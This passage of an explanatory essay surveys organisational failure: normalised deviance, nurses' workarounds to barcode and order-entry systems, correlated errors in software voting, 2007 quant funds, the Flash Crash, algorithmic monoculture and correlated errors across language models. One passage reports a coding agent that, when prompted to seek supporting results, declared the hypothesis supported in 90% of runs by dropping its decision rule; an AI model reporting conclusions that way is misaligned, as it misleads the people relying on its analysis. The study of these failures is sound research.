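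The same difficulty applies to Vaughan's own theory. Every shuttle mission returned with anomalies on many parts, and engineers judged many of them acceptable, though NASA did stop flights for some problems, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Alongside the boosters, NASA had classed more than 700 components as parts whose failure would be catastrophic. If Vaughan had visited in 1985 and listed every deviation that had become normal, her list would have included the O-rings, but also many deviations that never hurt anyone. To show that normalisation predicts disaster, a researcher would also have to count the harmless cases.

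Hardly anyone has done so, because researchers choose cases that ended badly. The Alaska crash allows a rough comparison, because the regulator then ordered inspections of more than 1,100 planes with the same kind of jackscrew. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that 22 of them had problems worth recording, from grit in the grease to a failed wear test. Alaska, which lubricated its jackscrews every 2,500 hours, had the most. Across the airlines, however, longer intervals between lubrications were not clearly associated with more wear. Alaska's long interval may still have contributed to the crash, since the inspections measured wear at only one moment and airlines differ in how well they apply the grease. But the interval looks less obviously fatal when Alaska is compared with other airlines than when the crash is studied alone.

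Broader evidence comes from a systematic review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), which applies the idea to AI laboratories, the review found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector. Barkett and colleagues infer that these dynamics occur in any organisation that manages risk under competitive pressure. The review does make it unlikely that normalised deviance was peculiar to NASA, but it does not show how many organisations drift without coming to harm, or how many fail without drifting, and a forecast would need both numbers. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit for their own three cases, *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which they say show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

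Some critics want to drop the idea of drift into failure. In *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), John Stoop calls it a "mystifying construct" that ignores engineering design and the economic reasons for optimising work. The blog post *Fallibility realised is not drift into failure* attacks a study of the 2010 Pike River mine disaster for accepting Dekker's premise and then arranging the event to fit it. Dekker and Shawn Pruchnicki's *Drifting into failure* (2014) is open to criticism because it describes the period before an accident as one of gradually increasing but "essentially unrecognised" risk. If nobody can recognise the risk until the accident, no observation beforehand could count against the theory.

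That concedes more than the cases require, because the departures themselves were often on record. Anyone at Alaska Airlines could have compared the 1996 greasing interval with the manufacturer's first recommendation. People at the weekly scheduling meeting could see the empty chair, and the Black Hawk pilots had complained in October 1993. But nobody could tell from these signs how close the danger was, or whether it would ever arrive. Rasmussen's boundary is hard to locate in advance and, as the course notes *Rasmussen and practical drift* point out, it moves.

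So a manager who finds that staff have stopped following a rule cannot tell from that alone whether to worry. It helps to know who else still relies on the rule. When the coalition exempted the helicopters from waiting for the fighter sweep, it could have seen the risk by asking what the F-15 pilots would assume about any aircraft they met on the way in.

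## Workarounds in computerised hospitals, 2003 to 2014

Managers can ask who relies on a broken rule only if they know somebody is breaking it. On hospital wards, managers often don't know, because nurses are good at getting past obstacles and rarely mention it afterwards. A *workaround* is an informal way of getting work done when the official system or rule obstructs it. Researchers studied hospital workarounds closely in the 2000s, while hospitals were replacing handwritten prescriptions and paper drug charts with computers.

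### Quiet repairs on the ward

Hospital workarounds predate computers. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, report on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The researchers had chosen eight of the nine for their reputation for excellent nursing, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the workarounds they saw.

They saw 194 failures, or about one every 74 minutes. Only 28 of these were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or unnecessarily. The other 166 were what Tucker and Edmondson call problems, where a nurse could not do a task as planned because something was missing, broken or in the way. For instance, a drug had not arrived, or the kitchen had sent an ordinary meal to a diabetic patient. In 91% of the problems, the nurse had not properly received information or material from someone else.

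For 93% of the problems, the nurse got what the patient needed and carried on, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. Nurses did more for the other 7%, though Tucker and Edmondson set a low bar and counted anything that drew attention to the problem. A nurse ran into five or six problems in an eight-hour shift, so at that rate someone else would hear about one every two or three shifts.

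One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, including some for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen than its staff expected, and the people who supplied the linen did not learn that they had sent too little. Nurses rarely told the people responsible about a problem. One who did had received a sleeping child on a special bed that should have stayed in intensive care. She sent the bed back, then rang the intensive-care manager to explain the mistake so that it would not happen again. She began by saying that she did not want to get anyone in trouble.

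The nurses had reasons for keeping quiet. Hospitals staffed the wards so tightly that nurses had no time to look for causes, and 70% of those interviewed believed that their manager expected them to cope alone. Most also enjoyed solving problems by themselves. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially good at it, and Tucker told the paper that there was "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". Hiring more nurses like these would probably make the hospital's faults harder to see. Tucker and Edmondson suggest that a hospital that wants to learn needs a "noisy complainer", who fixes the problem and then makes a fuss about it.

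The study measured 33 minutes of lost time a shift. It did not measure harm to patients, although one patient spent an extra night in intensive care because a drug had not arrived from the pharmacy. The Tavistock researchers found the same kind of slow loss in coal mines, where one group's shortcuts made work for the next.

The computer scientist Les Gasser had described similar efforts in computerised offices in 1986. He found that computer systems seldom fit the work exactly, so people rearranged their work to suit the machine, did extra work to make up for its gaps, or used it in ways its designers had not intended. Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, trace the term *articulation work* to the sociologist Anselm Strauss, who used it for the effort of fitting many separate tasks together. Gasser applied it to computing, to mean managing the points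 where chains of tasks meet. The nurse carrying linen down the corridor was doing articulation work, which kept the ward running but hid the linen service's problems from anyone who judged it by the state of the beds.

### A barcode that was not on the patient

Computers were supposed to remove some of these gaps, but they added others. In 2005 Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues published a study of computerised prescribing, in which doctors order drugs and tests on a screen. They found 22 ways the system at one teaching hospital made medication errors more likely. For example, reminders to renew an antibiotic still went on the paper chart, where doctors who now ordered on screen could miss them. A later review, *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department*, also lists ignored renewal notices among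 the new errors, along with rigid ordering forms that can produce a wrong order.

Koppel's next study examined the last step, when a nurse gives the drug. Mistakes at this point are the least likely to be caught in time, so many hospitals had bought barcode systems. Under the official procedure, the nurse scans a staff badge, fetches the drugs, compares their labels with the electronic record, scans each drug, scans the patient's wristband, gives the drug and records it. If the drug, the patient and the order do not match, an alarm appears.

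That sequence is work as imagined. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied work as done at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006 for *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and read the systems' logs. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. The causes included dead batteries, barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them, computer carts too big for patients' rooms, and tablets that pharmacies sent in a different strength from the one ordered.

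The logs cover four of the hospitals for December 2005. Staff overrode the drug check, recording a dose without a confirming scan, in 31,772 of 307,698 cases (10.3%). For more than three-quarters of these overrides, the logged reason was that the barcode would not scan. Staff overrode the patient check in 6,035 of 142,203 cases (4.2%). These cases are occasions on which a patient received drugs, so one patient could appear many times, although the paper's abstract describes the 4.2% as a share of patients.

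When a wristband gets wet and will not scan, the nurse can override the check and enter a reason each time. But it is quicker to print a second copy of the patient's barcode and tape it to the doorjamb, where it can be scanned without waking the patient. This workaround is more troubling than an override, which is at least visible. Koppel and colleagues found copies on doorjambs, clipboards, supply cupboards and scanners, and on rings that nurses wore at their belts. Some nurses wore several patients' barcodes on a sleeve.

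The software only compares a barcode with an order. Scanning a wristband identifies the patient because the patient is wearing it, but scanning a copy taped to the doorjamb doesn't show who is in the room. If the ward moves someone else into the room and the old barcode stays up, a nurse can scan it, scan the drug that the previous patient was due, and hear no alarm. The wrong patient then gets the drug, and the record shows a correct scan. Koppel and colleagues learned of the copied wristbands from observation, interviews and meetings, because in the logs a scan of a copy looks like any other scan.

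They also found nurses who had stopped checking labels and wristbands by eye because they trusted the scanner. Either habit alone leaves one check in place. A nurse who scans a barcode on the doorjamb but reads the name on the wristband will still notice the wrong patient in the bed. Relying on the scanner is fairly safe while the barcode is on the patient. But if a nurse who relies on the scanner covers a shift in a room where the barcode is on the doorjamb, both checks are gone, even though neither nurse has changed their habits. This is Rasmussen's worry about layers of protection, applied to a single ward.

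Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or injuries, so their study does not show how often this happens. The barcodes clearly did some good. Over a later twelve months at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient. More careful nurses could have refused to copy wristbands, but they could not have removed most of the causes of the workarounds, such as wristbands that were not waterproof. Problems with the technology or the organisation contributed to all 15 types of workaround.

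Managers may also be wrong about their own wards. For The Record (2009), a trade magazine, describes a hospital that set up teams to look for the causes Koppel and colleagues had listed. Some staff there had not thought of their shortcut as a safety matter, and others had believed their barcode process was working properly. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review, still finds that a poor fit with clinical work can easily undermine the technology's benefits.

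### The dispute over children's hospitals

Computerised prescribing generally reduces medication errors. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis that excluded studies of children, linked it to about half as many medication errors and half as many preventable injuries from drugs. *Intervention Component Analysis (ICA)* covers 20 trials in children, most of which also had good results, but one found a significant increase in deaths.

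In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched to a commercial computer system made by Cerner. Doctors there expected deaths to fall. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) counted deaths among children transferred from other hospitals for specialised care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 (2.80%) died. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 (6.57%) died. At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died. After adjustment for other differences between the two groups, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high after the switch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

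A critically ill child may need several drugs within minutes of arriving. Before the switch, doctors could write orders while the child was still on the way, and a nurse could take drugs from a dispensing machine and prepare them at once. Afterwards, nobody could enter an order until the child had arrived and been registered. Joseph Carcillo, one of Han's co-authors, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that ordering could take 10 to 20 clicks, and that doctors could not add orders while a pharmacist had the file open. The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) adds that a nurse then had to activate the order and the pharmacy had to review it before the drug was available.

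Most of these steps were meant to prevent mistakes, and they probably did. The hospital said the system had halved medication errors, according to Health Imaging's *Cerner to make EHR a reality at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh*. A month before Han's paper appeared, Upperman, Staley and Friend (2005), in *The introduction of computerized physician order entry and change management*, presented the system's introduction as a success. Both accounts could be true, because a count of medication errors need not include the right drug given too late. But the hospital also said drugs were now reaching patients faster, so any delay may have been temporary or limited to emergencies.

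Han and colleagues' study could not show what caused the deaths, because it compared two periods at one hospital and the second was short. The season does not seem to explain the rise, since a comparison with the same five months a year earlier gave a similar result. A harder problem is that the hospital changed so much at once. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, list five changes, including the new software, the move of drug dispensing to a central pharmacy, and greater distance between doctors and nurses while orders were being written. The whole hospital switched over in six days, and *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007) describes it as surprising that staff had trained three months earlier.

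Two other children's hospitals then installed the same company's system without a rise in deaths. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) reports on the hospital in Seattle, and Friedman (2010) reports on the one at Stanford.

| Hospital and year of the switch | Patients counted | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2002 | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
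| Seattle, 2003 | All children in intensive care | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle, 2003 | Transferred children in intensive care | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Stanford, 2007 | Inpatients across the hospital | Baseline | 20% lower |

Neither fall in Seattle was statistically significant, and Friedman notes that other improvements in care may have contributed to the one at Stanford.

Seattle switched after Pittsburgh, which let its leaders go through the problems with their counterparts there first. According to Del Beccaro and colleagues, the leaders prepared standard sets of orders that doctors could enter quickly, and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. They also kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency.

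Christopher Longhurst, who led clinical computing at the Stanford hospital, concluded in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". This slightly overstates the case, because by his own account Stanford had customised the product heavily, so its doctors were not using quite the same software as Pittsburgh's. The hospitals also counted different patients. Seattle's study included only 284 transferred children, which works out at roughly 14 deaths before the switch and nine after it, too few to rule out a modest increase in risk. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, gathered comments from seven experts and concluded that the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies were "almost non-comparable".

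Two Dutch hospitals that ran the same ordering system on the same computer offer a cleaner comparison. OHSU's *CPOE Bibliography* (2019) summarises a 2004 paper by Jos Aarts and Marc Berg, which found that the system's introduction failed at the university hospital and succeeded at the regional one. The software cannot explain that difference. The summary mentions no failure in patients' care.

The software still mattered in Pittsburgh. The program determined how many clicks an order took, but a child had to wait for those clicks only if the hospital had left no other way to get the drug. If the new arrangement did cause the extra deaths, this was fully an organisational failure, because doctors, nurses and pharmacists each completed the step that the hospital required of them. Even a faster doctor could not have entered an order for a child who was still in an ambulance.

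### Which workarounds to keep

Seattle's emergency route was in effect a workaround that the hospital had approved in advance. Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how people keep a system going in conditions its designers did not foresee, would consider that normal. Erik Hollnagel, one of the field's founders, argues that work usually goes well because people make everyday adjustments, and that the same adjustments sometimes lead to accidents. An investigator who studies only the accidents will see the adjustments that failed and recommend stricter rules. A badly designed system may become more dangerous if staff obey those rules.

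The barcode study supports part of this. Koppel and colleagues write that workarounds "may be beneficial, neutral, or dangerous", and they doubt that more rules would reduce them. A nurse who gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan it has made a reasonable trade-off. Tucker and Edmondson would agree that the patient in front of the nurse comes first, but they object that the nurse then moves on and the fault remains.

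In 2014 Steven Alter, who studies information systems, offered a general theory of workarounds that covers both kinds. He treats a workaround as an adaptation in pursuit of a goal. Lee and colleagues set out the stages when they applied them to an employee who got round the limits of an AI tool. A person's goals clash with what the system allows, and the person sees a need for a way past it, thinks of possible workarounds, picks one and carries it out. The nurse with the urgent drug and the nurse with the tape both go through these stages, and both mean well. So a manager can't tell which workaround to worry about from whether the person had good intentions, or even reasoned well.

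It is more useful to compare workarounds by what they lead other people to believe. An override and a copied wristband both let a nurse proceed when a band will not scan, and neither confirms who is in the bed. But an override is logged with a reason. In that one month of logs, 3,631 entries recorded a missing or unreadable wristband, which should be enough to prompt a manager to look for better wristbands. Scanning a copy creates a false record that the check took place, which the next nurse, the doctor and the hospital's auditors will all believe. The borrowed linen was more mildly misleading, because it left the other unit's shelf emptier than its staff had reason to expect.

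A record helps only if someone acts on it. Koppel and colleagues found that the workarounds were "neither rare nor secret", and that committees discussed them routinely. A nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study said that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." Staff may also change what they count as worth reporting. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review, describes a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what an error was, a practice that can give a ward an excellent record even when errors occur.

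Approving a workaround, as Seattle did, deals with much of this, because the hospital can then plan for it and tell the pharmacists to expect it. Informing the people affected matters as much as approving the workaround. The helicopter crews over northern Iraq had official permission to enter the zone before the fighters' sweep, but the fighter pilots did not know about it.

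## Shared models and shared errors, from trading floors to language models

On hospital wards, a check often failed because someone had stopped doing it and the people relying on it did not know. A check can also fail when everyone does it faithfully, if the second checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first. In the claims office, an appeal against the misread clause fails for this reason. *Correlated errors* are errors that tend to occur together, so adding people or checks removes fewer of them than expected. In the best-known experiment on correlated errors, students wrote computer programs.

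### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers often guard against a faulty component by installing three and following the majority. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed doing the same with software and called the method N-version programming. Several teams write a program from one specification without talking to one another, the versions run side by side, and the system takes the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, and they fail independently, a given pair will fail together on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s Airbus was running two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310.

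In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program to decide whether radar reflections showed an incoming threat. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

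Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

The students had not copied from one another, and the shared failures occurred across both universities. Some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

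Supporters of N-version programming blamed the students' casual methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs written under a stricter procedure. They also reported that a single program failed on average on 700 tests in a million, while three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the trios would have failed on only about one test in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk about fortyfold.

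Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, running 23 models between them, and asked for the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in the million tests that followed. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Using another company's agent or another language did not remove the overlap. In the most common mistake, a program should have found the smallest circle enclosing three points but instead calculated the circle passing through all three, which is sometimes larger.

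Ron and colleagues nevertheless call voting a success. Across all 17,296 possible trios, the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131, and 11,844 trios never failed. But 10,296 of the trios could not have failed, because they contained at least two of the flawless programs. The trios that did fail averaged about 416 failures and none had more than 419, which is roughly what one shared mistake would produce. Voting removed individual faults, including those of one program that failed 10,469 times on its own, but not the shared mistake, which was presumably the circle.

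### How much a small correlation matters

Suppose an office makes N decisions a day, each with a probability p of being wrong. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the two are always right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is Np, whatever r may be. The variance, which measures how widely the daily total swings around that average, is

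Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each decision contributes p(1 − p) to the variance and has a covariance of r × p(1 − p) with each of the N − 1 others. Adding these up gives the bracketed term.

At 1,000 decisions a day and a 2% error rate, the mean is 20 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the variance is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6. The standard deviation, its square root, is about 4.4, so days with more than 30 errors are rare. If the correlation between errors, r, is 0.05, the mean is still 20, but the variance is about 51 times larger and the standard deviation rises to about 32.

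A correlation of 0.05 has a large effect because 1,000 decisions form almost half a million pairs, yet nobody comparing two handlers' files would notice it. Daily error counts can't spread evenly around 20, since none can fall below zero. One pattern that fits these figures is about 13 errors a day on nineteen days out of twenty and about 156 on the twentieth.

A shared tool can therefore improve the average and make the worst days worse. Suppose the office starts with independent errors at a rate of 2%, then adopts an assistant that halves the rate to 1% but introduces a correlation of 0.05 between errors. In the same kind of pattern, the office now makes about 5 errors a day on nineteen days out of twenty and about 107 on the other. In an ordinary week, the manager sees errors fall by three-quarters. But the office, which almost never had a day with 50 errors before, now has one with more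 than 100 every working month.

The office should choose the option with the better average if each error does the same harm and someone can correct it later. It should hesitate if 107 wrong refusals in a day would overwhelm the people who handle appeals, or if they would all fall on the same customers.

*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student prize essay, applies the formula to a simulated firm whose staff defer to the same AI. Average errors fall by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. Hatmi assumed that the AI becomes less competent in the same quarters that an outside shock strikes. The figures illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence of its size in a real firm.

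Similar arithmetic applies to two checks on one piece of work. The chance that both miss an error is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance between their misses. Suppose each check misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors get past both checks. If the misses correlate at 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045, and 5.5% of errors get past both. The second check then catches only 45% of the errors that the first one misses, although it catches 90% of errors when tested alone.

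In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses this rule to criticise the standards for verifying software, including software that one AI writes and another reviews. The standards treat a check as independent if a separate organisation carries it out. Ghanem points out that two organisations can be separate in every other respect and still license the same model, so the correlation has to be measured on the pair of checks rather than inferred from an organisation chart.

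### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in America suffered losses that were practically impossible according to their risk models. These funds used computer models to pick hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds to bet against, in equal amounts, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would largely cancel out. They lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, when the market hardly moved. The following week, the press reported that the funds had lost between 5% and 30% that month. The finance chief of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

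Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that one or more large funds closed out a portfolio in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Selling the shares in the portfolio pushed their prices down, and buying back the shares that had been sold short pushed those prices up. Other funds' models had picked many of the same shares, so these funds lost money too. Their managers cut their positions to limit the damage, which moved prices further in the same direction. By Friday prices had largely recovered, but the funds that had cut their positions missed part of the rebound.

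The funds could lose money together even if none of their models was wrong about any company. Khandani and Lo ask the reader to imagine that many funds buy shares with odd-numbered identification codes and bet against those with even numbers. The strategy is meaningless, but if one large fund suddenly abandons it, all the others lose. The danger comes from holding the same positions as other funds, and a fund cannot detect this by examining its own portfolio.

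The managers estimated their risk using past prices, from a period with no mass sale by funds like their own. One bank's analyst wrote afterwards that the risk models had not been "calibrated for quant managers/models becoming our own asset class". Competition had also made the funds more fragile. As more money went into these strategies, returns shrank, and managers borrowed more to keep their profits up. If all of them had agreed to borrow less, each would have had a reason to break the agreement.

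If Khandani and Lo are right, the case meets all three tests, except that a market failed rather than a single organisation. Each manager and model kept within the fund's own limits, and the losses came from the overlap between funds' holdings. Better share-picking would not have helped, and might have led more funds to the same shares. A risk model that accounted for other funds' holdings would have helped, but funds kept their positions secret, so nobody had the data to build one.

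The evidence is indirect. Khandani and Lo did not have any fund's trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying yesterday's losers and selling yesterday's winners, and found that it would have suffered similar losses. In a sequel, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades. They concluded that funds had been selling since July, and that from 8 August the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had also pulled back. They withdrew an earlier remark that people in the industry already knew what had happened, because those people may not have seen much beyond their own part in it.

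### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) puts the temporary loss in market value at about $1 trillion.

The two American market regulators traced the start of the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index as a hedge. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the program the trader used, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is sensible in a calm market, where high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders were buying the contracts and quickly reselling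 them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster just as the real buyers were running out.

Other firms then had to decide whether to keep trading. In the regulators' account, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the firms considered whether the prices might be a data error, how the fall affected their risk limits and the day's profits, whether an exchange might cancel their trades, and whether their systems could handle the volume. Some offered worse prices, some traded less and some stopped. Each firm acted prudently, but together they removed the buyers that the market needed. In the futures market, the fall ended after the exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, which in Perrow's terms gave a tightly coupled system a little slack.

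This is a weaker example than August 2007, because a more careful trader with a better program might well have prevented the crash by putting a price limit on one order. The firms were also not all using the same model. Their withdrawals were correlated because their controls had the same gap. Each firm watched its own position and could not see how many others were leaving.

### Why firms choose the shared tool anyway

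The fund managers of 2007 did not know how much their portfolios overlapped. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms may end up worse off with a shared tool even if they know exactly what it will do. They studied *algorithmic monoculture*, the use of the same or similar models by many decision-makers. In their hiring model, firms hire from one pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm the same ranking.

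A small example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Two firms, in random order, each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is good. Each firm's staff rank the good candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. Each firm hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

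| | Chance that firm A hires the good candidate | Chance that firm B does | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

Firm A does better with the algorithm whatever B does. Switching raises A's chance from 44% to 50.5% if B relies on its staff, and from 40.5% to 42.5% if B has already switched. The same holds for B, so both switch and end up at 42.5%, below the 44% they started with. When the top name on a shared list is wrong, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and is right half the time. Its own staff would have assessed the two remaining candidates afresh and been right 70% of the time.

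In this example, the firms' loss from sharing the algorithm becomes a gain once it puts the good candidate first more than 76% of the time. So monoculture harms the firms most when the shared tool is only somewhat better than the people it replaces.

Shared models can also harm applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a person who applies to many firms but gets something closer to one chance, because the firms' models make the same mistakes. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had named this problem *outcome homogenisation* in 2022. Their measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would refuse one good applicant in 1,000. If all three actually refuse 20 in 1,000,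 the ratio is 20.

Bommasani's group found that training systems on the same data reliably made the outcomes more alike. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, which depended a good deal on how developers had adapted it. Cohen and colleagues prove that a developer with only one dataset can sometimes train several accurate models that fail on different people, if the errors come from random choices made during training. But if the data happen to contain nobody from some small group, every model may reject that group's members.

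### What researchers have measured in language models

A firm might hope to avoid all this by buying from several AI companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different the companies' models are. They took the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

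| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| First leaderboard (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| Second leaderboard (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than one who picks at random. The agreement also distorts testing. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it scored models weaker than itself too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

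These percentages are not the r in the variance formula, and not all of them reflect a defect specific to AI. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong probably tend to choose those too.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms choosing at random, fewer than one applicant in 100 would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The comparison with random choice overstates the effect of shared models, though, because competent firms would all turn down a person who cannot do the job. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that monoculture can be good for applicants on average. If firms agree on whom they want, the people they choose get several offers and can take the best,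 and about as many people find work as when firms disagree.

Forecasting offers a more direct measure of correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from the 2024 generation, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of a yes on 568 yes-or-no questions that the forecasting site Metaculus had already settled. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The three models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent.

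The method exaggerates how similarly the models reason. If an event surprises everyone, all the forecasts err in the same direction, even if the forecasters reasoned differently. The same is true of human forecasters, but the human range comes from a different study with different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts before and after the launch. The crowd had moved towards what the models would later predict, but also towards the right answers. Once Spiro allowed for the move towards the right answers, he could not distinguish the models' remaining influence from zero.

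This is only mildly reassuring. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. The Metaculus crowd was also much more accurate than any of the three models, so it had little reason to copy them. An office worker who knows less than the assistant has more reason to defer, and automation bias makes deference even more likely.

Another of Spiro's results suggests that people and models may share errors without copying. Before ChatGPT existed, the crowd already tended to err on the same kinds of question as the models did later, possibly because the models had learned from human writing. The comparison covers only five categories of question, so the evidence is very limited. But if the pattern holds more widely, a human reviewer is a less independent check on a model than an organisation would assume, even if the reviewer hasn't seen the model's answer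 first.

The clearest result against the worry that AI makes research more uniform comes from social science. In a well-known earlier study, 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and they analysed it in very different ways. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each, and compared the runs with 20 of the human teams. If the worry were correct, the runs should have converged on one method.

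Codex's analyses were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human ones. On one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy, both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction, perhaps because they build such scales in similar ways. Overall, though, a journal that received 20 papers by these agents would have seen at least as much variety of method as in 20 papers by people.

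The agents' conclusions were much easier to sway. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 10% of its runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the figure rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. It had mostly dropped the rule for deciding what counted as support. So if one manager wrote a leading prompt and 20 analysts used it, a research department could get 20 reports with the same unjustified conclusion, even if the agent's methods varied widely from run to run.

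## Automated decisions in government, 2013 to 2023

One bad rule in a government computer can give hundreds of thousands of people debts they don't owe. Governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands wrongly accused large numbers of benefit claimants of fraud or of owing money. The technology was mostly simple. Michigan and Australia applied fixed rules by computer, while the Dutch tax authority also used a statistical model to choose which families to check. Reviewers and judges later examined the records, so it is unusually clear how officials used the computer's output and what happened to the warnings.

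### Michigan's fraud findings

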